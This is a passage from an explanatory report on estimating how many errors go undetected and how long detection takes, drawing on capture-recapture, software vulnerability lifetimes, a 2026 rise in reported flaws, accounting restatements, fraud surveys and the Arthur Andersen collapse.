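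Analysts can check the assumption only as more data arrive. The second figure for the 2025 cohort will be available at the end of 2026. If it is 240, the old pattern has held. If it is 260, the factor has risen from 1.5 to 1.63, and either reviewers were slower in 2025 or someone searched harder in 2026. More formal methods use the entry date as an explanatory variable. Seaman and colleagues describe one that can test whether delays are longer in newer cohorts, within the range of delays that the data cover.

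### Errors that would never surface

None of these methods can estimate how many errors nobody will ever find. The chain ladder predicts that by the end of 2027 people will have found 264 errors from 2025. The triangle would be the same whether those were all the errors in that cohort or another 264 stayed hidden forever.

Seaman and colleagues prove that if the longest observable delay is *m*, the data can show what share of the delays up to *m* are shorter than, say, a week, but not what share of all delays exceed *m*. The observed latencies could have the same distribution whether every error was eventually found or only one in a thousand was. Kalbfleisch and Lawless had the same problem in an earlier analysis of AIDS, because records of diagnosed patients could not establish how many people were infected in total.

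A model with an assumed shape, such as an exponential curve, does produce an estimate, but only by extrapolating. In the COVID-19 data, Seaman and colleagues fitted each of two common curves in four ways. The estimated share of deaths more than 30 days after the first symptoms ranged from 21% to 88%, although the two curves looked much more alike over the delays that the data covered. A good fit to the early part of a distribution is therefore weak evidence about the rest.

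### Comparing two independent reviewers

Reviewers can learn about undiscovered errors without waiting if two people review the same work separately and see how often they find the same errors. Ecologists use this idea, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and then see how many of the next catch have marks.

If the first reviewer finds *n*₁ errors, the second finds *n*₂, and *m* of these are the same, then

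estimated total = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

Suppose the first reviewer finds 40 errors, the second finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second reviewer caught 20 of the first reviewer's 40, which suggests a catch rate of 50%. If 30 errors are half of the total, the total is 60. Together the reviewers found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50, so about 10 remain. The same figures give the first reviewer's catch rate, 20/30 or 67%.

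Small overlaps make the estimate unstable. With an overlap of 15 instead of 20, the estimated total would be 80. Someone also has to decide when two comments describe the same error and remove false alarms, which inflate the total because reviewers are unlikely to share them.

A bigger problem is that the formula assumes independence. An error that one reviewer finds must be no more likely than any other to be found by the second. In practice some errors are obvious and others are subtle, so reviewers tend to find the same ones. Suppose that a document contains 50 obvious errors, which each reviewer has an 80% chance of catching, and 50 subtle ones, which each has a 20% chance of catching. On average, the reviewers do as follows:

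| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually present | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Found by the first reviewer | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Found by the second reviewer | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Found by both | 32 | 2 | 34 |

The estimated total is 50 × 50 / 34, or about 74. The reviewers have found 66 different errors, so the estimate suggests that 8 are left, when there are really 34. If neither reviewer could find any of the subtle errors, the estimate would be 40 × 40 / 32 = 50, which would leave out all the subtle errors.

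Splitting errors by difficulty helps, if someone can judge the difficulty. In the table, the formula gives the right answer when applied to each column separately: 40 × 40 / 32 = 50 and 10 × 10 / 2 = 50. The estimate will instead be too high if one reviewer concentrates on security and the other on arithmetic, because they will find few of the same errors.

Shared AI tools could also make the trend misleading. Suppose two reviewers work independently and each catches 50 of 100 errors, with an overlap of 25. The estimated total of 100 errors and the estimated catch rate of 50% are both correct. If the reviewers then adopt the same AI assistant and each still catches 50 errors, but with an overlap of 34, the estimated catch rate rises to 68% even though the number of different errors they find together falls from 75 to 66.

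### Separating making an error from finding it

Sometimes only one person reviews each piece of work, and the analyst has to explain why some kinds of work have more recorded errors than others. The difficulty is that

chance of a recorded error = chance of an error × chance that someone finds it

If the recorded error rate halves after a team adopts AI, the AI may have halved the errors, or it may have made them harder to notice, so reviewers catch half as many.

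Jonathan Feinstein (1990), in *Detection Controlled Estimation*, developed models for this problem that jointly estimate one equation for whether an error or violation occurs and another for whether someone detects it. Researchers who study company accounts face the same problem because they can see only the misstatements, or material errors, that came to light and were corrected in a restatement of the published accounts. Barton, Burnett and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Separating the Probability of Committing and Detecting Misstatements*, use a bivariate probit model, in which one equation gives the probability of a misstatement, the other gives the probability of its detection, and the researcher observes only whether both happened. They re-examined three earlier studies and concluded that researchers who judge accounting quality by restatements should consider this approach.

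Even with two equations, the analyst needs something that affects detection but not the errors themselves, or the reverse. Suppose a company assigns documents to three reviewers at random, and they find 30, 20 and 10 errors per hundred documents. Random assignment makes the documents comparable, so the first reviewer must be three times as effective as the third. The total number of errors is harder to determine. There may be 30 per hundred documents, with the first reviewer catching all of them, or 60, with the first reviewer catching half. To choose between these, the analyst needs either another source of data or an assumption about the shape of the distributions, which is weaker evidence.

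Feinstein applied the approach to tax in *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection* (1991), using audits by the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) of returns from 1982 and 1985. His model estimated a separate detection rate for each examiner who had audited at least 15 returns in the sample. There were 43 such examiners in each year. The model allowed for examiners finding all, some or none of the evasion on a return. On average, they found about half. For 1985, the model's estimate of total evasion was 1.96 times the amount the audits had uncovered, with a 90% confidence interval from about 1.5 to 2.5.

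The resulting estimate of the nation's unpaid taxable income was close to the IRS's own, but the model changed the interpretation of the audit records. Differences between examiners mattered at least as much as differences between taxpayers in explaining how much evasion the audits found. A group of taxpayers could therefore look unusually honest because its examiners were lenient or less skilled. Feinstein urged caution about the 50% figure because the absolute level is difficult to identify. The model also assumes that examiners never report evasion where there is none.

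Ignoring detection can also lead to a false conclusion about what makes checking effective. *On Controlling for Misstatement Risk* (Moon, Shipman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from auditing, though it doesn't use a bivariate probit. An earlier study found that companies that paid higher audit fees were less likely to have misstated accounts, which suggests that more auditing prevents errors. But this result appeared only when the study controlled for whether a company later restated its previous year's accounts.

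Moon and colleagues argue that the timing of detection explains the result. If two companies both misstate their accounts in 2004 and 2005, one might discover the error in 2006 and the other in 2007. The first company's auditor charges more in 2006 because of the extra work and the higher perceived risk, and that year's accounts are correct. The second company pays the usual fee in 2006 and repeats the error. In the 2006 data, the higher fee goes with the correct accounts, but the discovery caused both. Among the real companies that Moon and colleagues examined, high fees were linked to fewer misstatements only in those that had to restate the previous year's accounts. A company that compares spending on review with later errors could also wrongly credit the spending for fewer errors, because teams may review more just after discovering and fixing a serious error.

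Another approach is to model why people break the rules. *How Common Are Intentional GAAP Violations?* (Zakolyukina, 2018) models chief executives who can raise their company's share price by misstating earnings, in violation of US accounting rules (GAAP), but who lose money if they are caught. It estimates the chance of detection at 13.91% over five years. This kind of model can estimate undetected deliberate violations, but it can't be applied to honest mistakes because it assumes that people choose to break the rules.

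For AI-assisted work, an organisation could make these estimates much more credible by assigning reviewers at random and recording who reviewed what. It would still need a way to determine the absolute error rate. *Approaches for Estimating Noncompliance* (1999) lists intensive data collection on a small sample as an alternative to detection-controlled models, but the two can be combined. If a reviewer found 30 errors per hundred documents and a much more thorough check of a sample of them finds 60 per hundred, the reviewer caught at most half. Organisations can also use planted errors, or an outside event that brings new scrutiny to old work, as happened to the clients of the auditor Arthur Andersen after it collapsed in 2002.

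## Records of software defects and security flaws

For about half a century, programmers have recorded errors that slip past review, and they have traced some of them to the line of code where the error began. The older figures compare errors caught before release with errors caught after it. Databases of security flaws are more useful, because researchers can often estimate how long a flaw went unnoticed. In 2026, people abruptly began reporting far more flaws that had survived for a decade or longer.

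### An old benchmark for removal efficiency

In 2011, Jones put the average defect removal efficiency of US software projects at about 85%, with the best projects over 99%. He based the average on more than 13,000 projects and broke it down by where the errors came from. The table gives errors per function point, a unit of program size based on what the program does for its users.

| Source of the error | Errors entering | Errors left at release | Share removed before release |
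|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 1.00 | 0.23 | 77% |
| Design | 1.25 | 0.19 | 85% |
| Coding | 1.75 | 0.09 | 95% |
| Documents | 0.60 | 0.12 | 80% |
| Faulty repairs | 0.40 | 0.12 | 70% |
| **Total** | 5.00 | 0.75 | 85% |

If these figures are right, mistakes in the requirements make up a fifth of the errors introduced but nearly a third of those that escape. Jones also reported that formal code inspections caught 85% of defects on average, informal peer reviews 50%, and most kinds of testing less than half.

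Jones's figures are hard to check. He began collecting data at IBM in the 1970s and later did benchmark studies for companies that called him in. In his article he calls the averages approximate, and he doesn't list the projects or explain how he chose them. He says that companies that don't measure removal efficiency usually turn out to be well below 85%, but such companies may have no full record of the errors they caught early, so someone presumably had to estimate how many there were. Bolton found that the US averages never changed, which is another reason to doubt them.

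The article has an arithmetic mistake in a worked example that readers can check. The example starts with 5,000 defects. Unit testing removes 1,900 and the repairs introduce 133 new ones, which should leave 3,233. The article gives 2,967 because it subtracts the new defects instead of adding them.

The International Software Benchmark Standards Group also publishes removal figures, but it counts defects over a shorter period, so its figures are hard to compare with Jones's. A US average from 2011 is also a poor baseline for AI-assisted work. An organisation learns more by comparing its figures with its own earlier ones, counted in the same way.

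### Dating a flaw from version history

Security flaws have better records. A disclosed flaw usually gets an identifier in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), and people also call the flaw itself a "CVE". The catalogue shows roughly when a flaw became public, but not when it entered the code. For open-source software, researchers can estimate the entry date from the version history, which records every change to the code (a "commit") with its date and author.

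The researchers start from the commit that fixed the flaw and look up when someone last edited each line that the fix changed. Git, the most popular version control system, has a "blame" command for this. The lines often have different dates, so the researchers have to choose which date to use.

Suppose a fix in January 2018 changes four lines. Programmers last edited two of them in January 2012, one in January 2014 and one in January 2016. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (Li and Paxson, 2017) dates the flaw from the most recent edit, making it two years old. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) averages the dates, weighting each commit by the number of lines traced to it. Its estimate is the average of 6, 6, 4 and 2 years, which is four and a half years.

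Li and Paxson meant their estimate of the flaws' age as a lower bound, and it can be much too low. If someone tidied up a faulty line last week, the flaw looks a week old. About 6.5% of the flaws in their data appeared to be less than ten days old, but manual inspection showed that these were older. They also had to leave out the 23% of fixes that only added lines, since a new line has no earlier date.

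Alexopoulos and colleagues tested both methods on 1,171 flaws that developers, security teams or other researchers had already traced to their origin. These flaws had lasted 1,248 days on average. Li and Paxson's method underestimated this average by 347 days, and the averaging method overestimated it by 117. Neither method is reliable for a single flaw. Even the averaging method's errors had a standard deviation of more than 900 days, so Alexopoulos and colleagues reported only averages over at least 20 flaws.

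Li and Paxson dated flaws from 682 projects and found that a third had lasted more than three years. Alexopoulos and colleagues studied 11 large projects written mainly in C or C++ and found that flaws lasted about four years on average. Project averages ranged from about two years in Chromium, the browser on which Chrome is based, to nearly nine in the network tool tcpdump.

Li and Paxson found almost no correlation between a flaw's severity score and its lifetime. Lifetimes did vary widely by type of flaw, with a median of 230 days for SQL injection, a common weakness of websites, and 781 days for buffer overflows. But Alexopoulos and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between types within a single project. The type of flaw may therefore matter less than the software it occurs in, so an organisation that moves from websites to operating systems could find that its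 detection latency triples even if its reviewers stay the same.

Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the flaws fixed each year were getting older. In the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, their average age rose by about 155 days per year between 2011 and 2020. Average ages would rise even if reviewers were as good as ever, because the data group flaws by the year they were fixed, and a flaw can't be older than the code. The kernel's Git history begins in April 2005, so a flaw fixed in 2011 could have a recorded age of at most about six years, compared with fifteen for one fixed in 2020. Alexopoulos and colleagues also link the trend to the ageing of the code.

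### Time to discovery and time to repair

Most of these lifetimes end when the flaw is fixed, not when it is discovered, but the difference is usually small compared with the total. GitHub's *Securing the world's software* (2021) estimates that a flaw in an open-source package typically goes undetected for 218 weeks and then takes 4.4 weeks to fix. On those estimates, 98% of the time would pass before discovery. The 218-week figure is probably too high, as GitHub acknowledges, because security notices often just list every version up to a certain one as affected, and GitHub counted from the earliest of these.

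*What Happens When We Fuzz?* (Keller, Meyers and Meneely, 2023) examines bugs found by OSS-Fuzz, a service that feeds generated input to open-source programs and records what makes them crash. Bugs had been in the code for a median of 324 days when developers fixed them, but the median time from detection to fix was only 2 days. The researchers could trace the origin of only about 8,100 of the 44,102 reports they collected.

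Keller and colleagues compare the 324 days with Li and Paxson's 438 and conclude that OSS-Fuzz has helped shorten bug lifetimes. The comparison is weak because the two studies dated bugs differently and covered different projects, and most OSS-Fuzz bugs aren't security flaws. OSS-Fuzz also couldn't have caught many of the bugs early, since 47% of those with a known origin were already in the code when the project adopted it.

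Some studies of a flaw's "lifetime" don't measure how long it took to discover. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues, 2025) measures from the first public trace of a flaw, either its publication or the first commit that mentions its identifier, and by then someone has already found it. The study also excludes fixes that came more than a year after publication, which lowers the median. The similarly titled *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities*, which also examines how flaws enter the code, reports that half of them remained unfixed for more than a year.

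Fixes in the Linux kernel face another delay because developers maintain several old versions, or branches, alongside the current one, and a fix has to reach each one separately. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (Przymus, Weiner and colleagues, 2026) covers 6,464 flaws in six long-term branches. It counts each flaw once for every affected release line the researchers could date, so the lifetimes it reports combine discovery, repair and the spread of the fix. The median lifetime was 1,112 days in the newest branch and 2,677 in the oldest.

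They conclude that newer kernels get fixes sooner. That may be true, but an old branch contains mostly old code, so its flaws would be older even if every fix reached all branches on the same day. The record also doesn't show when the oldest flaws were introduced. When Linus Torvalds moved the kernel to Git in 2005, he left out the earlier history, and many flaws now appear to date from the first Git commit.

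| Study | Clock starts | Clock stops | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Paxson | Latest edit to the lines later fixed | Fix | 438 days (median of project medians) |
| Alexopoulos and colleagues | Average date of the related edits | Fix | 1,078 days (median) |
| GitHub | Earliest version that may have the flaw | Disclosure | 218 weeks |
| Keller and colleagues | Commit that probably introduced the bug | Fix | 324 days (median) |
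| Przymus and colleagues (2025) | First public trace | Last commit naming the flaw | 34 days (median) |
| Przymus and colleagues (2026, kernel) | Commit that probably introduced the flaw | Fix in each branch | 1,976 days (median) |

Anyone who lined up the last two rows as a trend would conclude that lifetimes had grown almost sixtyfold in a year.

### The surge of old flaws in 2026

Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, counted 89,749 CVE records of published flaws from January to October 2026, more than double the 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The monthly count rose from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October. The share rated critical or high also rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% in July to October 2026.

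Counts like these can jump because the rules change. In February 2024 the kernel's developers took over assigning CVE identifiers to its flaws and began issuing about ten times as many. That can't explain the 2026 surge, because the new rules already applied in 2025. The surge also covered every class of flaw and about two thirds of the largest organisations that issue records, so it was too broad to come from one organisation's rules.

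Reports of old flaws grew even faster than reports overall. Among flaws whose code Lbath and colleagues could date, severe ones at least ten years old were reported at 6 to 11 times their 2025 monthly rate between July and October 2026. Most of this increase followed the overall rise in reports, but the old flaws' share of dated records also grew, by 6 to 9 percentage points. As a hypothetical example, if dated reports rise from 100 a month to 500 and the share of old flaws rises from 10% to 18%, the number of old flaws goes from 10 to 90. Had the share stayed at 10%, the number would still have reached 50.

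The change in the share helps explain what happened. If the searchers had only become twice as fast at finding every kind of flaw, they would have found twice as many flaws, both young and old. The average age of the flaws they found would have stayed the same at first, then fallen as the backlog shrank. For the average to rise, they have to find flaws that earlier methods rarely found, or search neglected old code. Recorded latency then gets longer because detection has improved.

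OSS-Fuzz had the same effect on a smaller scale. When a project adopted the service, it first found a batch of existing bugs. Discoveries then fell over time in 95% of the projects that Keller and colleagues studied. Without the older bugs in the count, discoveries fell in only 52%, so much of the apparent improvement came from working through the backlog.

AI is a likely cause of the 2026 surge, but nobody knows how much of it AI caused. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of flaws, some in code that experts and automated tests had examined for years. Independent firms confirmed 91% of the 1,752 findings they assessed. Records that name an AI system as the finder rose from 268 in all of 2025 to 2,290 in the first ten months of 2026. These are less than 3% of the total, but most records don't name any tool.

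Lbath and colleagues could determine the age of most kernel flaws but only 2 to 3% of flaws in other software. Those few may be unusual, since they come from software whose release history researchers could reconstruct. The ages also run from the first affected release to the fix, so they include repair time as well as the time to detection.

Even a complete set of ages wouldn't show whether checking got worse in 2026. A flaw introduced in 2014 and found in 2026 is evidence about the reviewers of 2014 and everyone who looked at the code in between. To judge recent reviewers, an analyst would have to group recent flaws by when they were introduced and compare the groups over equal periods. The surge makes this harder because flaws from early 2026 were exposed to the new tools within months, so they may show short latencies even if human reviewers had become more careless.

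It is also unclear whether insiders or outsiders found most of the flaws. Records that vendors and projects issued for their own software rose 2.8 times, while those from third parties rose 1.6 times. This suggests that owners found more of their own flaws, though an owner can also issue a record for a flaw that an outsider reported. Among the 43% of records in 2026 that credit a finder, 70% of the credits went to people or groups who had never received one before. Measuring the share of flaws found by outsiders would require a field that shows whether the finder worked for the owner.

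Repair times have hardly changed. The Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes flaws on to vendors, gives a report date and a release date for every case. Among 1,417 sampled cases, the median time to a fix was between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026. This median covers only flaws that vendors fixed, so it can look steady while unfixed reports pile up. There are signs of such a backlog. By November 2026, outside maintainers had fixed 165 of the 3,216 flaws that Anthropic had reported to them directly, or 5%. But some of those reports were recent, and even before AI tools, maintainers fixed only about a quarter of one automated kernel tester's bug reports within 90 days. Still, if flaws keep getting easier to find, latency measured up to the fix will increasingly reflect how busy maintainers are.

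### Secret flaws and unnoticed intruders

Public records leave out flaws that someone has found and kept secret, for example to use in an attack. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, obtained private data on more than 200 such flaws from 2002 to 2016, which let it count flaws missing from public databases. According to Federal Times' *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers* (2017), the flaws had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years, and 40% of them were still not publicly known. Lbath and colleagues cite RAND's estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of such flaws each year. Latency in public records therefore covers the time until someone first reports a flaw, which can be years after someone first found it.

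An earlier study cited by Lbath and colleagues found that attacks using undisclosed flaws went on for an average of 312 days before the flaw became public. Mandiant, a security company that investigates break-ins, reports a related measure in its yearly *M-Trends* reports called "dwell time", which is how long an intruder has been inside a network before anyone notices. It also reports how often victims first hear about an intrusion from an outsider. The series is therefore a rare long record of both detection latency and the share of intrusions discovered by outsiders, although it covers failures to notice an intruder rather than errors in a piece of work.

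*M-Trends* also reports the time between the release of a patch and the first observed attack, which averaged 63 days in 2018 and 2019 but only 5 days in 2023. The estimate for 2025 is minus 7 days, meaning that attacks typically began a week before the patch. This measure of attackers' speed is easy to mistake for dwell time, which measures how long defenders take to notice an attack.

Ransomware attacks, in which intruders lock a victim's files and demand payment, make dwell time hard to interpret. Unlike spies, who try to stay hidden, these intruders have to announce themselves to get paid. They therefore decide when the dwell time ends, and the victim's defences may have detected nothing.

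More ransomware can therefore shorten the recorded dwell time even if defenders don't improve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that defenders find quiet intruders at a constant rate, half of them within 60 days, and that ransomware gangs announce themselves after 5 days. If ransomware makes up 20% of intrusions, the median dwell time is 41 days. If its share rises to 40% and defenders find quiet intruders no faster, the median falls to 16 days.

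The share of intrusions discovered by outsiders depends on whether a ransom note counts as outside discovery. If outsiders discover half of the quiet intrusions, counting the note as outside discovery makes the share rise from 60% to 70% as ransomware spreads, while counting it as the victim's own discovery makes the share fall from 40% to 30%. Splitting the record by type of intrusion removes this problem. Among quiet intrusions, the median time to detection stays at 60 days and the outside share stays at 50%.

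## Records of misstated company accounts

When a US listed company finds a serious error in accounts it has already published, it must correct them and say which periods were wrong, so researchers don't have to reconstruct when the error began, as they do with software. Company accounts also provide one of the few direct estimates of how many errors nobody finds, because the collapse of a large auditor in 2002 suddenly brought new scrutiny to hundreds of companies.

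### From misstatement to restatement

A restatement is a correction to the accounts of earlier periods. *2021 Financial Restatements* (Audit Analytics, 2022) describes three ways a company can fix an error. If the error would matter to a reasonable investor, the company announces that its old accounts are unreliable and reissues them (a "Big R" restatement). For a lesser error, it either revises the old figures in its next report (a "little r" restatement) or adjusts the current period's accounts. These adjustments don't count as restatements, so the yearly restatement totals omit them.

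Suppose a company starts recording sales too early in January 2022 and keeps doing so until the end of 2023. It announces the error on 31 May 2024 and files corrected accounts on 15 July. Analysts measure three different intervals:

| Interval | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restated period | Start of the misstatement | End of the misstatement | 730 days |
| Detection period | End of the misstatement | Announcement | 152 days |
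| Disclosure window | Announcement | Corrected accounts | 45 days |

Detection latency is different from all of these and varies by report. If the first wrong report came out at the end of April 2022, its error lasted 25 months before the announcement. The error in the 2023 annual report, published in late February 2024, lasted three months.

The restated period is the time covered by the misstated accounts, and the detection period runs from the end of that time to the announcement of the misstatement. A company that misreported for ten years and announced it a month later would therefore have a detection period of one month. *The Timeliness of Restatement Disclosures and Financial Reporting Credibility* (Hirschey, Smith and Wilson, 2015) found shorter detection periods at companies with independent boards and large auditors. Detection periods also became shorter after 2002, when the Sarbanes-Oxley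 Act tightened US rules on auditing.

### Why restatements have become rarer

Companies filed 391 restatements in 2025, 18% fewer than the 477 in 2024, according to the latest edition of Ideagen's *Financial restatements report*, which uses the Audit Analytics database. Only 2020 had fewer in the twenty years the database covers. An earlier edition gives an average restated period of 438 days for 2023, up from 2022.

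The longer-term trend is also downward, apart from 2021. That year, the US Securities and Exchange Commission issued guidance on how special purpose acquisition companies (SPACs) should account for their shares and warrants. SPACs are shell companies that raise money to buy an existing business. SPACs filed more than 1,000 restatements in 2021 and 13 in 2025.

Restatements declined partly because there were fewer companies. Audit Analytics counted more than 10,000 companies filing accounts with the SEC in 2010 and 7,300 in 2020. But the share of companies that restated also fell, from 13.6% in 2006 to 4.8% in 2020.

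The Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms, thinks accounts have improved. Its paper *What ten years of restatement trends tell us* (2024) credits simpler accounting rules and better internal controls. It also reports that the average restated period fell to a low of 1.05 years, and that 46% of restatements in 2022 affected only interim accounts, such as quarterly reports, which had not yet been audited. NACD, an association of company directors, reads the shorter periods as a sign that companies find errors sooner.

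Weaker detection could produce the same apparent improvement. Suppose companies make 100 restatements a year, of which 30 affect only interim accounts and cover 0.4 years on average, while 70 affect annual accounts and cover 1.8 years. If auditors then miss half of the annual errors they used to find, restatements fall from 100 to 65, the interim share rises from 30% to 46%, and the average restated period falls from 1.4 years to 1.2.

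Two US regulators brought 39 enforcement actions against auditors in 2025, down from 58 in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters' *Audit Enforcement Actions Fall Sharply in 2025*. The drop could mean better audits, but both regulators had new leaders with a different approach to enforcement. Inspections are more informative because inspectors examine audits directly. They found at least one deficiency in 292 of 836 audits of listed companies and similar bodies, or 35%, according to Thomson Reuters' *Global audit regulators report slight rise in inspection findings in 2025 survey*. In these audits, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for some part of the opinion, although the accounts may still have been correct.

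Companies must report on whether their internal controls work, but those that restated their accounts generally reported a weakness only after announcing the restatement, according to Mayer Brown's *CAQ Report on Financial Statement Restatement Trends*.

### Misstatements that companies did not correct

A company restates its accounts only when someone finds a misstatement and the company agrees to correct it. A scandal over share options showed how often companies fail to find or correct misstatements.

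Share options let executives buy shares later at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day they receive the options. Some companies secretly backdated options to a day when the price was low, which made them more valuable, and left the extra cost out of their accounts. Curtis, Donelson and Hopkins (2019), in *Revealing Corporate Financial Misreporting*, used public information to identify companies that had, with 95% probability, materially misstated their earnings in this way. Only 11.5% of them restated their earnings. With a 99% threshold, the share was 16.1%.

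Wrongly identified companies can't explain the low figure, because even if 5% of the companies were innocent, at most 12.1% of the guilty ones restated. Press coverage of backdating had alerted boards to the risk, so many didn't investigate or decided against a correction. Companies that did restate tended to be larger, with more independent boards and a higher risk of lawsuits. They were also more likely to have a chief financial officer who had played no part in the backdating.

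Backdating was deliberate and embarrassing, so companies may correct honest mistakes more often than they corrected backdating. Still, Curtis and colleagues' result means that a fall in restatements could occur because companies have become less willing to admit errors.

### Who finds fraud

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) surveys fraud examiners every two years about cases they have investigated. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. All involve people who abused their jobs to enrich themselves at their employer's expense. Most cases involved stolen or misused assets, and only 6% involved falsified company accounts.

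The typical fraud lasted 12 months before detection. A third were detected within six months, while 5% lasted more than five years. Frauds involving false accounts typically lasted 24 months. The median duration was 8 months for frauds by ordinary employees and 23 months for those by owners and executives.

Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, internal audits 15%, and reviews by managers 13%. External audits found about 3% or less. Employees sent 55% of the tips. Outsiders such as customers and suppliers sent about a third, so their tips exposed roughly 15% of all the frauds. Counting external auditors and the police as well, outsiders discovered about a fifth of the frauds.

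The cases are not a random sample. Examiners volunteered them, 43% came from the United States and Canada, and a fraud had to arouse enough suspicion for someone to investigate it. The median duration fell from 18 months in the 2016 edition to 12 in 2022 and has stayed there. Detection may have become faster, but examiners may instead be reporting different kinds of cases, or the longest frauds may no longer be detected.

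The survey also can't show which detection method works best. Frauds found through surveillance had typically lasted 6 months, compared with 24 for those the police reported to the employer, and ACFE suggests that active methods can find fraud up to four times faster. But a fraud reported by the police has usually escaped the employer's own checks, so it has already lasted longer than most.

Outsiders play a larger part in exposing fraud at big companies. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds from 1996 to 2004 at US companies with assets of more than $750 million. They read about 800 news articles per case to work out who first brought the fraud to light. In 64 cases it was the company's own management or board, mostly after a change of managers or a financial crisis. The other 152 broke down as follows:

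| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14.5% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| The SEC | 7% |

Stock analysts and smaller groups account for most of the rest. If employees count as insiders, outsiders exposed 58% of all 216 frauds, nearly three times the share in the ACFE survey. Part of the difference arises because Dyck and colleagues started from shareholder lawsuits, so their data omit frauds that a company stopped before the public heard of them.

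Incentives help explain who exposes fraud. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15% of those who didn't expose a client's fraud. Among employees who gave their names, 82% said they had been fired, quit under pressure, or had their duties changed significantly. US law rewards people who report fraud against the government, which is common in healthcare. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in that industry but only 14% elsewhere. As in the two-rate model, a larger reward for outsiders would raise their share of discoveries even if insiders were as careful as before.

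### The Arthur Andersen experiment

Both surveys cover only detected frauds. To estimate how many go undetected, researchers need a group of companies whose accounts suddenly get much closer scrutiny for a reason unrelated to their own conduct, as happened to Arthur Andersen's clients after the firm collapsed.

In 2001, Andersen audited about a fifth of large US listed companies, including the energy company Enron. Enron disclosed an SEC inquiry on 22 October, and a month later the New York Times reported on the damage to Andersen's reputation. Andersen collapsed in 2002, and its clients had to find new auditors.

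The auditors who replaced Andersen had good reason to look closely, since any fraud they missed might ruin them too. They charged a client more the longer Andersen had audited it, which suggests that they did extra work. Directors and managers wanted to clear their companies of suspicion, while short sellers and journalists were looking for another fraud like Enron's.

In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted misconduct that began before December 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Because nobody had foreseen Andersen's fall, the scrutiny that followed could not have deterred misconduct that had already begun. The approach also avoids the statistical assumptions of models such as the bivariate probit.

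It needs two assumptions of its own:

- Before Andersen's fall, misconduct was equally common among its clients and other companies.
- After its fall, all the existing misconduct at its former clients came to light.

Let *F* be the share of companies with misconduct and *D* the probability of detection under normal scrutiny. Then

share caught at other companies = *D* × *F*

share caught at former Andersen clients = 1 × *F*

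Dividing the first line by the second cancels *F* and leaves *D*. If 3% of ordinary companies and 9% of former Andersen clients are found to have misstated their accounts, normal scrutiny catches a third of misstatements.

Dyck and colleagues used four measures of misconduct. The case counts in the table follow from the totals and ratios they report.

| Measure | Former Andersen clients caught | Other companies caught | Detection probability |
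|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that auditors exposed | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 0.29 |
| Restatements, excluding clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 0.34 |
| Securities fraud lawsuits | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 0.47 |
| SEC enforcement releases | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 0.52 |

The second assumption is most plausible for misconduct that auditors can find, so Dyck and colleagues combined the first two measures for their best estimate, a detection probability of 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45). On average, 13.5% of companies were misstating accounts at a given time that they later restated. Dividing by 0.33 suggests that about 41% of companies were misstating their accounts in total. Most of these misstatements may not be fraud, because a restatement doesn't establish intent.

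The 0.33 is an upper bound because the new scrutiny probably missed some misconduct. If it found only 80% of the misconduct at former Andersen clients, the detection probability under normal scrutiny would be 0.33 × 0.8, or 0.26. The Enron scandal also made auditors and regulators more vigilant at other companies, which increased the number of cases caught there and raised the ratio.

The bound depends on the first assumption. If Andersen's clients had misbehaved more than other companies, their higher rate of exposure would partly reflect worse conduct, and the ratio would understate normal detection. Dyck and colleagues compared the two groups on eight measures for 1998 to 2000 and did not find Andersen's clients significantly worse on any of them. Still, 16.4% of Andersen's clients restated their accounts from those years, compared with 13.7% of other companies. If that gap reflected a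 real difference in misconduct, the restatement estimate would rise from 0.34 to 0.40.

A comparison of the same companies in 2004 to 2006 supports the method. By then the extra scrutiny had faded, and the rate of exposure at former Andersen clients no longer differed significantly from the rate at other companies. A lasting tendency to misbehave would probably have kept the former clients' rate higher. If the scrutiny had merely exposed misconduct earlier, their rate should have dropped below that of other companies, whose misconduct was still coming to light. The comparison is imprecise, however, especially for lawsuits, where the ratio was 0.63.

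The estimate covers one period, so it can't show whether detection has improved or declined since. Dyck and colleagues' earlier work suggests detection can change quickly. After the Enron and WorldCom scandals, auditors' share of exposed frauds rose from 6% to 24%.

### Whether new auditors find more errors

The scrutiny of Andersen's clients included review by new auditors. If a new reviewer helps in general, an organisation could find more errors just by rotating its reviewers. But an auditor who has worked with a company for years knows it better.

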